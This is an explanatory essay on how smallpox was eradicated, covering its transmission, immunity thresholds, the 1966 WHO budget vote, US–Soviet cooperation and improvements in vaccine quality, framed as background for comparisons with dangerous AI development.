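# Smallpox eradication, the conditions that made it possible, and whether dangerous AI development shares them

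## Smallpox, how it spread, and what eradication means

Smallpox was an infectious disease whose severe form killed a fifth or more of the people who caught it. It is the only human disease that people have deliberately ended everywhere. Variola virus, which caused it, belongs to the orthopoxviruses, a group that also includes cowpox, monkeypox and vaccinia, the virus in the later smallpox vaccines. By the end of the eighteenth century, smallpox was endemic (constantly present) almost everywhere except in remote, thinly populated places such as Australia and the Pacific islands. It killed an estimated 400 million people in the twentieth century alone (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020, *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*). The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, began its Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme on 1 January 1967. The last person to catch the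 disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

People concerned with dangerous AI cite smallpox eradication because it was a worldwide campaign that ended a threat rather than just managing it. How well the comparison holds depends on why the campaign worked, and it worked in good part because of how the disease behaved.

The fullest account is *Smallpox and its Eradication*, by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, which WHO published in 1988. Its five authors, one of them American and one Soviet, had mostly run the campaign themselves. Donald Henderson headed WHO's smallpox unit from 1966 to 1977, and Frank Fenner chaired the commission that certified the result. They had the best records, but also a stake in how the campaign was judged, which is more likely to have biased their assessments of strategy than their data on the virus.

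### From infection to scars

Smallpox came in two forms. Variola major, the severe one, killed 20% or more of unvaccinated patients in Asia; Meyer and colleagues put the figure at 30%. Variola minor, which doctors recognised only around the end of the nineteenth century, produced similar sores but killed about 1%. *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO history, gives death rates between these two levels, at 5–15%, for much of Africa. Death rates also depended heavily on age and vaccination. In six Indian states in 1974–1975, smallpox killed 26.5% of unvaccinated patients, 6.2% of vaccinated ones, and 46% of unvaccinated children under five.

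Both forms ran the same course.

| Stage | Usual length | Could the patient infect others? |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation, without symptoms | 7–19 days, mostly 10–14 | Hardly ever |
| Fever, headache, backache | 2–4 days | Sometimes |
| Early rash: sores in the mouth, then spots and blisters on the skin | About 4 days | Yes, at the peak |
| Hard pustules, which then scab over | To about the end of the second week of rash | Yes, but less and less |
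| Scabs falling off | About 6 days | In theory; rarely in practice |
| Pitted scars | Often permanent | No |

The virus usually entered through the nose, mouth or lungs. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) estimated the incubation period from 131 patients who had been exposed on a single day, so their date of infection was known. The average was 12.5 days. The paper estimated that 99% of infected people would fall ill within 18.6 days, and recommended a 23-day quarantine to allow for statistical error. Because the incubation period was so long, an infected traveller could cross a continent while still feeling well. It also gave health workers about two weeks between one round of cases and the next.

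Smallpox began with fever, and most patients with variola major stayed in bed. Two or three days later, sores opened in the mouth and throat and shed virus into the saliva, while the rash spread over the skin. Patients were most infectious during the first week of rash. The scabs that formed later contained plenty of live virus, but dried pus trapped it, and people exposed only at that stage seldom caught the disease. Health workers still isolated patients until the last scab fell off, as a precaution.

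Sources disagree about how often smallpox spread in the days just before the rash. *The Epidemiology of Smallpox* dates the start of infectiousness to the first day of rash and describes earlier transmission as very rare, and a study in rural Pakistan found no significant spread during the fever. Nishiura and colleagues found more early transmission. They used outbreaks in which investigators knew who had infected whom, and estimated the day of transmission from the incubation period and the gap between the two patients' first symptoms. They estimated that 2.7% of infections happened before the fever, 21.1% during its first three days, and 61.8% during the next three. Since the rash could appear on the second or third day of illness, some of the 21.1% probably came from patients who already had one. Even without adjusting for this, the estimates place about three quarters of all infections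 in the period when the patient was visibly ill.

Two other traits made the virus easier to eradicate. Survivors cleared it completely, whereas the chickenpox virus stays in the body and can re-emerge years later as shingles. And people who never fell ill seem to have infected almost nobody. Researchers in Calcutta did find variola virus in the throats of about 10% of patients' household contacts. Only a tenth of these carriers went on to develop smallpox, and the researchers warned against dismissing them. But field epidemiologists traced the vast majority of cases to somebody with a rash, and a campaign that looked for rashes could hardly have cleared India and Bangladesh if many silent carriers had been spreading the disease.

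### A slower disease than its reputation

The epidemiologists who worked on the campaign came to think that smallpox usually spread rather slowly, although its devastation of the Americas and the Pacific islands had given it a reputation as one of the most contagious diseases. Among unvaccinated people who shared a household with a variola major patient, an average of 58% caught it, compared with 76% in a similar study of measles. Among household contacts with a vaccination scar, the average was 4%. The difference between smallpox and measles was probably larger outside the household, because children with early measles still go to school, while smallpox patients were in bed. Smallpox patients with an obvious rash often travelled across India by train and bus, but they infected fellow passengers so rarely that doctors wrote up the cases.

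There were exceptions. In January 1970, an electrician just back from Karachi entered a hospital in Meschede, West Germany, with suspected typhoid. He had a dense rash and a bad cough, the air was dry, and the heating drove strong air currents up through the building. Nineteen other people across all three floors caught smallpox, including a visitor who spent fifteen minutes inside and never went near the ward.

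Patients with variola minor shed less virus but often felt well enough to walk about, which helps explain why it outlasted variola major in Britain, the United States and Brazil. Governments also had less reason to fight it because it killed only one patient in a hundred. In Ethiopia in the 1970s, variola minor ranked so low among local health problems that, according to the same chapter, the rest of the world had more to gain from its removal than Ethiopia did.

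### The burden in 1967

When the Intensified Programme started, smallpox was endemic in 31 countries or territories with a combined population of more than a billion, and about 10–15 million people there caught it each year. Estimates of deaths range from 1.5 to 2 million a year. In the early 1950s, about 150 years after vaccination was introduced, there were probably 50 million cases a year.

All of these numbers are estimates, because governments reported perhaps 1–2% of the cases that occurred and WHO's staff had to work out the rest. One method was to check children for pockmarks. In the Nigerian city of Kano, surveyors found them on the faces of 3.7% of those under 15. They corrected for faded scars, children who had died and cases among adults, and estimated that there had been about 34,500 cases over fifteen years. The authorities had recorded 2,805, or 8%. In rural Nigeria they had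 recorded only 1.3%, even though Nigeria had better health services than most endemic countries. WHO also revised its list of endemic countries. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the history, it later added Cameroon, Southern Rhodesia and Yemen, and concluded that Lesotho and Swaziland had probably been free of the disease all along.

### Control, elimination and eradication

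Public health officials use these three words for different achievements. The standard definitions come from a 1997 workshop, which Dowdle summarised in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*.

- **Control** means bringing a disease down to a level that people locally find acceptable. The effort has to continue or the disease comes back. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
- **Elimination** means bringing new cases, or new infections, to zero within a defined area. Here too the effort has to continue, since the disease can return from outside.
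- **Eradication** means bringing new infections to zero worldwide and permanently, so that the preventive measures can stop.

Elimination and eradication differ largely in who has to keep paying. Industrialised countries had eliminated smallpox by the 1950s, but travellers kept bringing it back, so those countries had to maintain costly national vaccination programmes. They could end that expense only once there were no cases anywhere in the world.

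The workshop also defined a further step, extinction, in which the pathogen no longer exists even in a laboratory. Smallpox is not extinct, because one laboratory in Russia and one in the United States still hold live virus. For this reason, Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, object to the clause about measures no longer being needed. They argue that routine vaccination could stop but surveillance and outbreak planning cannot, and they want the definition to include both. The objection is fair, though guarding the remaining stocks takes far less work than vaccinating every child.

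These terms are often used more loosely. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, examined the official goals for 27 infectious conditions and found that "elimination as a public health problem", a phrase WHO often uses, matches the 1997 definition of control. Smallpox was the only one of the 27 that had been eradicated.

### How many people must be immune

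Vaccination can stop a disease without reaching everybody. The share it has to reach can be calculated from the reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. If R0 is 2, one case leads to 2 more, then 4, then 8.

Now suppose that a share *p* of the population is immune, and that people mix at random. Of the R0 people whom a patient would have infected, a share *p* cannot catch the disease, so the patient infects

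R0 × (1 − *p*)

others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. Dividing by R0 gives 1 − *p* < 1/R0, and therefore

*p* > 1 − 1/R0.

With an R0 of 6, five of the six people whom each patient would have infected must be immune, which is 83%.

British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated R0 from outbreaks over three centuries. According to *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (CIDRAP News, 2001), their estimates were 3.5 to 6 in most settings, and at times 10 to 12 in hospitals and among poor people living in crowded conditions. Nishiura and colleagues collected other estimates. The right-hand column below shows the formula's result for each estimate.

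| Data behind the estimate | R0 | Share who must be immune |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and the United States, 18th–20th centuries | 3.5–6 | 71–83% |
| Paris, 17th century | 6.7 | 85% |
| Abakaliki, Nigeria, 1967 | 6.9 (range 4.5–10.1) | 86% (78–90%) |
| Hospitals and crowded, poor populations | 10–12 | 90–92% |

These estimates depend heavily on assumptions. An earlier analysis of the same Abakaliki outbreak gave an R0 of 1.1, which would put the threshold at 9%. It assumed that the whole population was susceptible at the start, when many people were already immune. Their immunity slowed the spread, so the analysis underestimated how contagious the virus was. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of post-war outbreaks in Europe and North America, cautions against basing policy on any single value, because the speed and pattern of spread varied so much with circumstances.

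The threshold also proved unreliable in the field. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues noted in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001) that outbreaks continued in parts of Asia, especially India, where more than 80% of people had apparently been vaccinated. One reason they suggest is that R0 rises where susceptible people live close together. The threshold also assumes that people mix at random, whereas smallpox passed mostly between members of a household. A district where 85% of people are immune can still contain hamlets where almost no one is. In 1964 a WHO expert committee responded by recommending the vaccination of 100% of the population, which was close to impossible in India.

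Another way to get below 1 is to cut the number of people each patient meets. Nishiura and colleagues calculate that if R0 is 6 and every patient goes into perfect isolation just before the rash appears, each one still infects 1.43 others on average, which is too many. But with 1.43 in place of 6 in the formula, the share of people who must be immune drops from 83% to 30%. Real isolation was never so perfect or prompt, so 30% is a lower limit rather than a forecast, but it gives an idea of how much isolation could reduce the vaccination needed.

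### Five conditions

Explanations of the campaign's success usually come down to five conditions. Three concern the virus and the vaccine. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the WHO history, includes them in a longer list of helpful traits, calls the combination unique among human infections, and warns against using the campaign as a template for other diseases. The remaining two, containment and superpower cooperation, are things people chose to do and might not have done. Stated as claims that the historical record could bear out or undermine, the five are:

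1. **No animal reservoir.** Variola virus persisted only in people, so once the last chain of human infection broke, it had nowhere to return from.
2. **Visible cases.** Almost everyone who could pass on the virus had a rash that an ordinary villager could recognise.
3. **Lasting immunity.** A single successful vaccination protected a person for years, long enough for the campaign to finish.
4. **Containment.** Finding outbreaks quickly and vaccinating the people around them stopped the disease in places where mass vaccination had failed to.
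5. **US–Soviet cooperation.** The two superpowers backed the same programme in the middle of the Cold War, and it would not have succeeded without both.

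## The Soviet proposal, the vote of 1966 and Cold War cooperation

The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958, and the United States committed to it in 1965. By then WHO's members had been voting for eradication for six years without paying for it. They gave the campaign a real budget only in 1966, when it passed with two votes more than it needed, and neither superpower had argued for the full amount.

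### From rejection to a unanimous vote

In 1953 Brock Chisholm, WHO's first Director-General, asked the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that sets WHO's policy, to launch a global smallpox campaign. At the time, WHO spent much of its effort advising individual governments, and Chisholm wanted a practical programme that would show every member what the organisation was for. He budgeted about US$131,000 a year for five years. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the WHO history, delegates from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Pakistan, objected that smallpox was a regional or even local problem and that too little was known about it. The British delegate warned that a campaign might be uneconomical and fail to raise WHO's prestige.

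WHO's regional committees showed no enthusiasm either, except in the Americas, where governments had agreed on a regional eradication programme in 1950. Chisholm's successor, the Brazilian Marcolino Candau, wrote to all member states offering help with smallpox control, but only two asked for consultants. In May 1955 the Assembly rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic. At the same session it adopted malaria eradication almost without dissent, though this was far costlier and more doubtful. Many senior health officials had made their careers in mosquito control, and the insecticide DDT was new and exciting, while smallpox vaccine was 150 years old.

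The Soviet Union missed these debates. It had walked out of WHO in 1948, complaining that too little aid reached Eastern Europe, and it returned under Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, as the historian Erez Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010). In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, presented a plan to eradicate smallpox to the Assembly in Minneapolis. He opened with Thomas Jefferson's prediction that future nations would know the disease only from history, made in an 1806 letter to Edward Jenner, the English physician who introduced vaccination.

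The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing it back. Zhdanov's main argument was that attacking the disease where it was endemic would be cheaper than vaccinating everyone at home for ever. He thought the job would take ten years, although the Soviet draft resolution suggested four or five. He also recommended isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, as the English city of Leicester had done, but the resolution left this out. To start the campaign, the Soviet government offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept well in hot climates.

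Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) found, in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, that Soviet diplomats had sent a first draft of their proposal to supporters in WHO's headquarters in March 1958. In it, they requested a special section at headquarters to help governments with smallpox control. The final version omitted that request, and WHO had no separate smallpox unit until 1965.

Delegates liked the idea and asked Candau to study it. He reported in 1959 that about 977 million people lived in endemic areas and that vaccinating them at 10 cents each would cost US$97.7 million. WHO and its partners had set aside less than US$200,000 for smallpox in 1960. Nobody in the debate mentioned the shortfall, and the Assembly voted unanimously for eradication. The plan in the resolution was to vaccinate 80% of the population of each endemic area within four or five years. The resolution set no end date and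 included no request for governments to report cases or contain outbreaks.

### Seven years on almost nothing

Governments in endemic countries were supposed to pay most of the cost, and WHO was to advise them. Between 1959 and 1966, WHO spent 27.2% of all the funds it handled on malaria and 0.6% on smallpox. For several years its only full-time smallpox employees were one medical officer and a secretary, while the malaria division in Geneva had 28 professional staff. By the end of 1965 WHO had sent five full-time smallpox advisers into the field, to countries with a combined population of less than 40 million.

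Candau appealed for donations every year. By the end of 1963 he had received US$7,880 in cash. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had paid heavily for the malaria campaign and refused to support another like it. Donated vaccine came in slowly and often failed WHO's quality tests. After an emergency appeal in June 1963, 15 countries pledged about 15 million doses, but eighteen months later WHO had accepted only 6.6 million, from four of those countries. India alone was short of 50–100 million doses a year, even with the roughly 100 million it was already receiving annually from the Soviet Union.

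WHO also judged progress by the number of vaccinations performed, which concealed how badly some campaigns were going. Assessors in India had found that far fewer people were immune than the official figures suggested, because some vaccinations had failed, vaccinators had revaccinated the same people, and officials had falsified their reports. Despite these findings, the WHO expert committee raised the target to 100% in 1964. Its advice strengthened Candau's view that eradication was impossible, because he had worked in Brazil and knew that nobody could vaccinate everyone in the Amazon.

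*The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980* lists the People's Republic of China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam among the governments that were not yet WHO members or had no direct representation in 1966. South Africa no longer took part, and colonial powers represented Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia. WHO could barely communicate with any of these territories, and three of them, all in southern Africa, still had endemic smallpox in 1967.

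The number of countries and territories with endemic smallpox fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in early 1967. Bhattacharya and Campani cite gains like these against the common story that little happened before the Americans arrived, which they blame partly on the WHO history. They also argue that early progress kept the international negotiations going. They are right that the early years achieved a lot, and the WHO history lists the countries that succeeded. But China accounted for 657 million of the people who no longer lived in an endemic country, and it stopped smallpox in about 1961 without WHO, which learned the details only in 1978. Delegates did know of some successes, because Candau told them in 1965 that 12 countries had apparently eliminated the disease since 1959. Their speeches were still mostly complaints, such as one Soviet delegate's remark that malaria was WHO's "favourite daughter"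 and smallpox its foster child.

### How a measles campaign came to include smallpox

The American commitment grew out of a measles vaccine trial. In 1961 researchers from the US National Institutes of Health tested a new vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. It worked, the country's government asked for a nationwide campaign, and neighbouring countries wanted the same. By 1965 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had promised measles vaccination to 11 countries, and it asked the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for technical help.

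Donald Henderson, then an epidemiologist at CDC, thought the plan made little sense. He expected measles to return once American aid stopped, because these countries could not afford to keep vaccinating against it. If a regional campaign eliminated smallpox, the result might last. He and his colleagues proposed a single programme against both diseases across western and central Africa, much larger than anything USAID had intended.

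The political timing was lucky, because President Lyndon Johnson had promised a new health initiative for 1965, which was International Cooperation Year and the twentieth anniversary of the United Nations. Two officials of the US Public Health Service, Benjamin Blood and James Watt, tried and failed to get him to endorse smallpox eradication for World Health Day in April. They tried again before the World Health Assembly met in May, and the White House announced that the United States would help to eradicate smallpox within a decade. CDC put forward its African plan two months later. In November the White House announced a campaign to protect 105 million people in 18 countries, later 20, against smallpox and measles.

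Manela puts more weight on the Vietnam War, which was damaging America's reputation in the developing world and gave Johnson a reason to look for generous gestures. The WHO history, which Henderson co-wrote, presents the decision as a by-product of the measles campaign that Washington accepted reluctantly. Both accounts can be true, since Johnson's staff wanted something to announce and a few health officials had a plan ready that USAID would probably not have produced by itself.

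### The vote of 1966

Candau now had to ask for money, although he doubted that eradication would work. Malaria eradication was in serious trouble, and a second failure could ruin WHO's technical reputation. He also thought that governments needed better basic health services before they could eliminate smallpox, and he feared that a special campaign would draw staff and money away from building them. So he presented the 1967 budget in two parts, the usual budget and a separate US$2.4 million for smallpox. This let members, who had repeatedly passed resolutions supporting eradication, decide separately whether to fund it.

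Most industrialised countries wanted to hold down the budgets of all UN agencies. The French delegate, Eugène Aujaleu, argued that WHO's budget should grow no faster than the economies of the countries that paid for most of it, and proposed about US$1 million for smallpox. The Soviet Union supported him, while the United States suggested US$1.4 million. Many developing countries backed Candau's figure, as did Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The Assembly voted on WHO's whole budget, which needed a two-thirds majority of the votes cast for or against it.

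| Proposal | Whole WHO budget | For smallpox | In favour | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | US$50.0 million | About US$1 million | 18 | 66 | 56 |
| United States | US$50.4 million | US$1.4 million | 36 | 54 | 60 |
| Candau | US$51.5 million | US$2.4 million | 60 | 26 | 58 |

Candau's budget passed with two votes more than it needed, the narrowest margin in WHO's history, and 12 members abstained. More than twice as many countries voted for it as against it, and some opponents objected to its size rather than to the campaign, so accounts that say smallpox eradication won by two votes are slightly misleading. The smallpox funding was small, averaging less than US$60,000 a year for each of the 41 countries that WHO expected to help. In constant dollars, WHO's regular spending on smallpox stayed close to this level until 1976.

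### Henderson goes to Geneva

WHO chose Henderson to run the programme. In 1965 he had helped write its plan with Isao Arita, a Japanese doctor who was then the smallpox unit's only medical officer. Senior officials thought the job was little more than distributing vaccine and equipment, and in July 1966 they cut the headquarters budget. Henderson's unit could have paid for only about three field trips a year, and for 3 months of consultants' time instead of 23. Henderson said he would withdraw. Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak epidemiologist who headed WHO's communicable disease division, supported him, and WHO restored the money. Henderson started work in November.

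Arita and Henderson, who both led the unit, later disagreed about Candau. Bhattacharya and Campani point out that Arita remembered him defending eradication before WHO's Executive Board in 1966, while Henderson remembered him working behind the scenes to block it. WHO's records contain evidence for both versions. Candau did request the full US$2.4 million. But right after the vote he privately told his regional directors that he doubted eradication was feasible, and in August two of his deputies told the regional offices that they could spend smallpox money on basic health services.

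Soviet leaders at first objected to having an American, Henderson, in charge, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Brookings Institution. The Soviet leaders later told Henderson they had checked him out and trusted him. He kept his CDC salary while he worked for WHO.

### What each side contributed

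The Soviet Union's main contribution was vaccine. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* puts its donations at more than 1,400 million doses between 1958 and 1979, compared with over 190 million from the United States. Some sources give smaller totals because most Soviet vaccine went directly to other governments, especially India's, rather than through WHO. WHO's own fund received 407 million doses from 27 countries between 1967 and 1979, and more than 60% of those doses were Soviet. In 1958 the Soviet Union offered WHO 25 million doses in total. Its yearly gift of 25 million doses began only with a new pledge in 1966, though CSIS dates it to Zhdanov's speech in 1958.

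The official accounts greatly understate the Soviet contribution. For 1967–1979, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* values it at US$8.8 million, compared with US$25.0 million for the United States and US$15.7 million for Sweden. But donors set the value of their own gifts, and they priced most vaccine at US$10–16 per thousand doses, although production in industrialised countries cost about US$30–40 per thousand. At that cost, the 1,400 million Soviet doses would have been worth US$42–56 million. The comparison is rough because some of those doses date from before 1967, but it shows that the Soviet Union was a major donor. CSIS gives a higher American figure, US$32 million. Totals differ partly because some include aid from before 1967.

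The United States mainly contributed money, equipment and people. By the end of 1966, CDC had recruited and trained 50 staff for western and central Africa. The United States paid for nearly everything there except local salaries, which governments covered, and fuel and vehicle repairs, which WHO paid for. It later provided nearly US$2 million to lease helicopters in Ethiopia.

The two countries worked together most closely inside WHO. Henderson's office in Geneva had only about ten people, and Soviet doctors served there for most of the campaign, first Georgii Nikolaevskij, then Anatolii Slepushkin, then Alexander Gromyko. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the WHO history, became the Assistant Director-General responsible for the programme in 1976. When the Soviet government wanted more of its nationals on the staff, Henderson travelled to Moscow to help review the candidates.

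Health workers around the world sent samples from suspected smallpox patients to WHO in Geneva. Once a week WHO flew them to a reference laboratory, alternating between CDC in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. WHO alternated to avoid overloading either laboratory, but this also meant the campaign relied equally on Soviet and American scientists to determine whether suspected cases were smallpox. WHO's staff did not know that the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon.

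The quality of Soviet vaccine was the most delicate problem, because a public complaint could have embarrassed the campaign's largest supplier. In 1958 Milton Siegel, an American official at WHO, had inserted a clause requiring all donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. After 1967 the smallpox unit applied it to every programme that WHO supported, including those using vaccine donated directly by one country to another. When some Soviet batches were found to be ineffective, Henderson raised the matter quietly with his Soviet counterparts and they resolved it, according to CSIS.

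### Why they did it

Both countries wanted to stop paying to guard against imported cases. Manela writes that the Soviet Union had hundreds of these a year, which seems too high, because the WHO history counts 537 between 1950 and 1957, or about 67 a year. But guarding against even a few was expensive. The United States was spending an estimated US$20 million a year on routine vaccination when the Assembly voted in 1966, and later studies put the real cost at nearly US$150 million. The extra US payment to WHO under Candau's smallpox budget was about US$800,000. Britain spent US$3.8 million just on controlling the outbreaks that travellers caused in 1962 and 1963.

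Savings alone cannot explain the timing, since the same savings were available in 1953, when the United States opposed Chisholm's plan. By the 1960s both governments also had political reasons. Soviet leaders were proud of having ended smallpox at home, and a bold proposal let them challenge American influence in an organisation they had just rejoined. Zhdanov himself had been looking for diseases to eliminate since the early 1950s, encouraged by Soviet successes against smallpox and guinea worm.

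American officials hoped that health aid would win friends in countries that might otherwise turn to communism. They also saw advantages in working through international bodies. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said in 1957 that "we then get credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics". USAID required the programmes it funded to buy American equipment, so some of the money returned to the United States.

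### A joint effort or two national ones

Manela calls the campaign arguably the most successful collaboration between the superpowers of the Cold War. He sees a paradox in this, because the superpowers' interest in poor countries grew out of their rivalry. In his 2010 conference paper, *Smallpox Eradication and the Practice of Global Governance*, he stresses that the campaign also needed political will in both rich and poor countries. Bob Reinhardt, in *The End of a Global Pox* (2015), instead studies the campaign as an exercise of American power. Bhattacharya and Campani criticise his book for barely mentioning the Soviet proposal and for portraying the later campaign as an extension of America's Cold War battlefields. They rate Manela's account more highly.

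The United States and the Soviet Union did give much of their aid separately. American money and vaccine went mostly to western and central Africa at first, while Soviet vaccine went mostly to India, Afghanistan, Burma and other Asian countries. Each government made its own agreements with the countries it helped. In 1966 both tried to give WHO less than Candau had asked for. CSIS writes that the United States "spearheaded" the Intensified Programme, which is hard to reconcile with the 1966 vote. CSIS also wrote its case study to find lessons for cooperation between the United States and China, so it had a reason to present the cooperation on smallpox as a model.

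Still, Reinhardt's emphasis leaves out too much. The Americans took up a proposal that Soviet delegates had kept pressing in the Assembly for seven years while WHO neglected it. The two governments then accepted one plan, one director and one set of vaccine standards, and each let the other's laboratory confirm cases. They needed to do little else together, because campaigns in Mali and Burma could have different sponsors as long as both used good vaccine and reported their cases to the same office.

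Whether eradication needed both superpowers depends on the period. In the 1960s nobody else offered comparable help. WHO's emergency appeal of 1963 brought in 6.6 million doses from the rest of the world in eighteen months, while the Soviet Union was sending India about 100 million a year. Direct aid between governments, mainly from the two superpowers, made up more than half of all international spending on the campaign from 1967 to 1970. After that their share shrank. India increasingly made its own vaccine, and Sweden gave more than US$9 million from 1974 to 1976 to keep the Indian campaign going when it was running short of money.

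## The vaccine and the evidence that protection lasted

Smallpox vaccine contained a live virus, and a dose didn't work if the virus had died. Before 1967, much of the vaccine in hot countries failed for this reason, so official vaccination totals overstated how many people were immune. Potent vaccine protected people for years and left a scar that anyone could check.

### How vaccinia protects against smallpox

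Jenner believed that his vaccine came from cowpox. At some point in the nineteenth century, most producers switched to vaccinia, apparently without knowing it. The origin of vaccinia is still uncertain. Meyer and colleagues suggest that it came from horsepox, because the core genome of a vaccine made in 1902 is 99.7% similar to that of horsepox virus.

Orthopoxviruses have such similar proteins that immunity to one protects against others. Vaccinators put a large dose of vaccinia into the outer layer of the skin, where it multiplied and spread to the lymph nodes and spleen. The body produced antibodies, T cells that attack infected cells, and memory cells that would react faster to a later infection. According to *Developments in Vaccination and Control Between 1900 and 1966*, a chapter of the WHO history, this response came sooner than the response to smallpox caught naturally.

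Vaccination could therefore still help somebody who had already caught the virus. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter, compares family contacts who were first vaccinated after exposure with contacts who were never vaccinated. In Madras, 18 of the 61 vaccinated contacts fell ill (30%), compared with 20 of the 42 unvaccinated (48%). In a Pakistani study, 12 of 16 vaccinated contacts fell ill (75%), compared with 26 of 27 unvaccinated (96%). The samples were small, but the effect mattered for containing outbreaks because health workers usually arrived after the first patient had exposed the family.

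### Why liquid vaccine failed in the heat

Most producers grew vaccinia on the shaved skin of calves or sheep, scraped off the infected pulp and mixed it with glycerol to make a liquid vaccine. Glycerol suppressed bacteria, but above 0 °C it also inactivated the virus. Countries with cool climates and reliable refrigerators could still use liquid vaccine, and Europe and North America eliminated smallpox with it. In the tropics, it lasted a few days without refrigeration. Medical officers in Tanganyika complained in 1919 that even the best vaccine worked in only 7–20% of people vaccinated for the first time. In Peru, health workers used mules to carry the vaccine in kerosene refrigerators.

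Freeze-drying solved the problem. The producer freezes the vaccine and removes the ice as vapour in a vacuum, and the vaccinator adds liquid just before use. French scientists made vaccine this way during the First World War, and between 1920 and 1940 Paris sent about 10 million doses a year to French colonies in Africa. When the American-backed campaign reached the region in 1967, its staff found less smallpox in the former French colonies, partly because of this vaccine.

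Nobody could yet make large amounts of consistently good dried vaccine. Leslie Collier, a graduate student at the Lister Institute in England, worked out why in the early 1950s. Producers added phenol to kill bacteria, and freezing concentrated the phenol enough to kill the virus too. Adding 5% peptone, a cheap protein product, prevented this. In a trial on Royal Air Force personnel, Collier's vaccine worked in 100% of first vaccinations after being stored for 64 weeks at 37 °C or 45 °C. An American vaccine worked in only 10% after 32 weeks at 37 °C.

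### Testing every producer

WHO's 1965 standard required 100 million infectious units per millilitre, and dried vaccine still had to meet it after four weeks at 37 °C. Laboratories measured the vaccine's strength by putting diluted vaccine on the membranes of chick embryos and counting the spots that formed. At full strength, fewer than one first vaccination in a thousand should fail. Some producers instead tested their vaccine on ten children and accepted nine successes, but vaccine about a thirtieth as strong could pass that test. Such weak vaccine often failed in people who had some immunity left from an earlier vaccination, and vaccinators mistook the lack of a reaction for proof that these people were still protected.

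Until 1967 WHO tested only the vaccine donated to it, less than 2% of what endemic countries needed, and producers sometimes waited more than a year for the results. That year Isao Arita surveyed the world's producers of freeze-dried vaccine. Of the 59 laboratories that replied, 31 said their last three batches had all been strong enough, and only 16 said all three had also passed the heat test. Six producers sent in 35 batches intended for the campaign to be tested independently. They presumably expected these batches to pass, but 22 failed. WHO's staff estimated that at most 10% of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met the standard, though they had not tested most of it.

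WHO had no laboratories of its own, so it contracted laboratories in Toronto and Bilthoven, the Netherlands, to test vaccine samples. In March 1968 it brought together vaccine experts from Moscow, Philadelphia and elsewhere to write a production manual. They toured the Soviet and American plants and compared production data. The Lister Institute refused to let them visit, for fear of losing trade secrets, but allowed one of its senior scientists to advise them. Arita then found that nearly all vaccine that survived an hour in boiling water would also pass the four-week heat test, so most good batches no longer had to wait a month.

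The share of batches that passed rose from 36% in 1967 to 78% in 1969 and 94% in 1973. Some of this improvement probably came from weak producers stopping production, as those in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zaire did. Batches from the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Soviet Union also failed at times, so rich countries' vaccine needed checking too. A campaign could succeed with some substandard vaccine if its staff were careful. Brazil eliminated smallpox even though three of its four laboratories often missed the heat standard. The WHO history attributes this mainly to careful storage and transport.

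### From the jet injector to the forked needle

The older vaccination methods were slow or hard to teach. Vaccinators scratched the skin, or pressed the side of a needle into a drop of vaccine. In South Asia many used a rotary lancet, a small spiked disc twisted into the arm. It left such painful sores that people refused vaccination.

The first replacement was the jet injector, a foot-pumped gun that shot vaccine into the skin under high pressure. American researchers tried it in Brazil's Amapá Territory in 1965. In one town, a team of 38 using the old method vaccinated 911 people in three hours. In another, a team of five with jet injectors vaccinated 1,335 in six hours, more than five times as many per person-hour. This comparison somewhat overstates the injector's advantage, because the larger team went from house to house and reached 90% of the population, while the smaller one mostly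 had people come to a collecting point and reached 79%.

Jet injectors were heavy and expensive, and they broke down. The bifurcated needle was a piece of steel wire with two prongs. Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia developed it in the 1960s from the idea of a sewing needle with the end of its eye ground off. When a vaccinator dipped it into the vaccine, a droplet stayed between the prongs. The vaccinator jabbed the skin 15 times within a circle about 5 mm across. WHO staff introduced this jabbing method after testing it in Africa, where it worked in 98.6–100% of first vaccinations.

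Each dip of the needle picked up about 0.0025 ml of vaccine, a quarter of the usual dose, so an ampoule that had provided 15–25 doses now provided 60–100. The needles cost US$5 per thousand, and vaccinators could reuse them after boiling or flaming them. In Egypt one needle performed as well in its last 86 revaccinations as in its first 86. Wyeth waived its royalties on needles made for WHO. Some of the money for early purchases came from WHO's South-East Asia regional office, which, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, had not managed to spend its 1967 smallpox budget.

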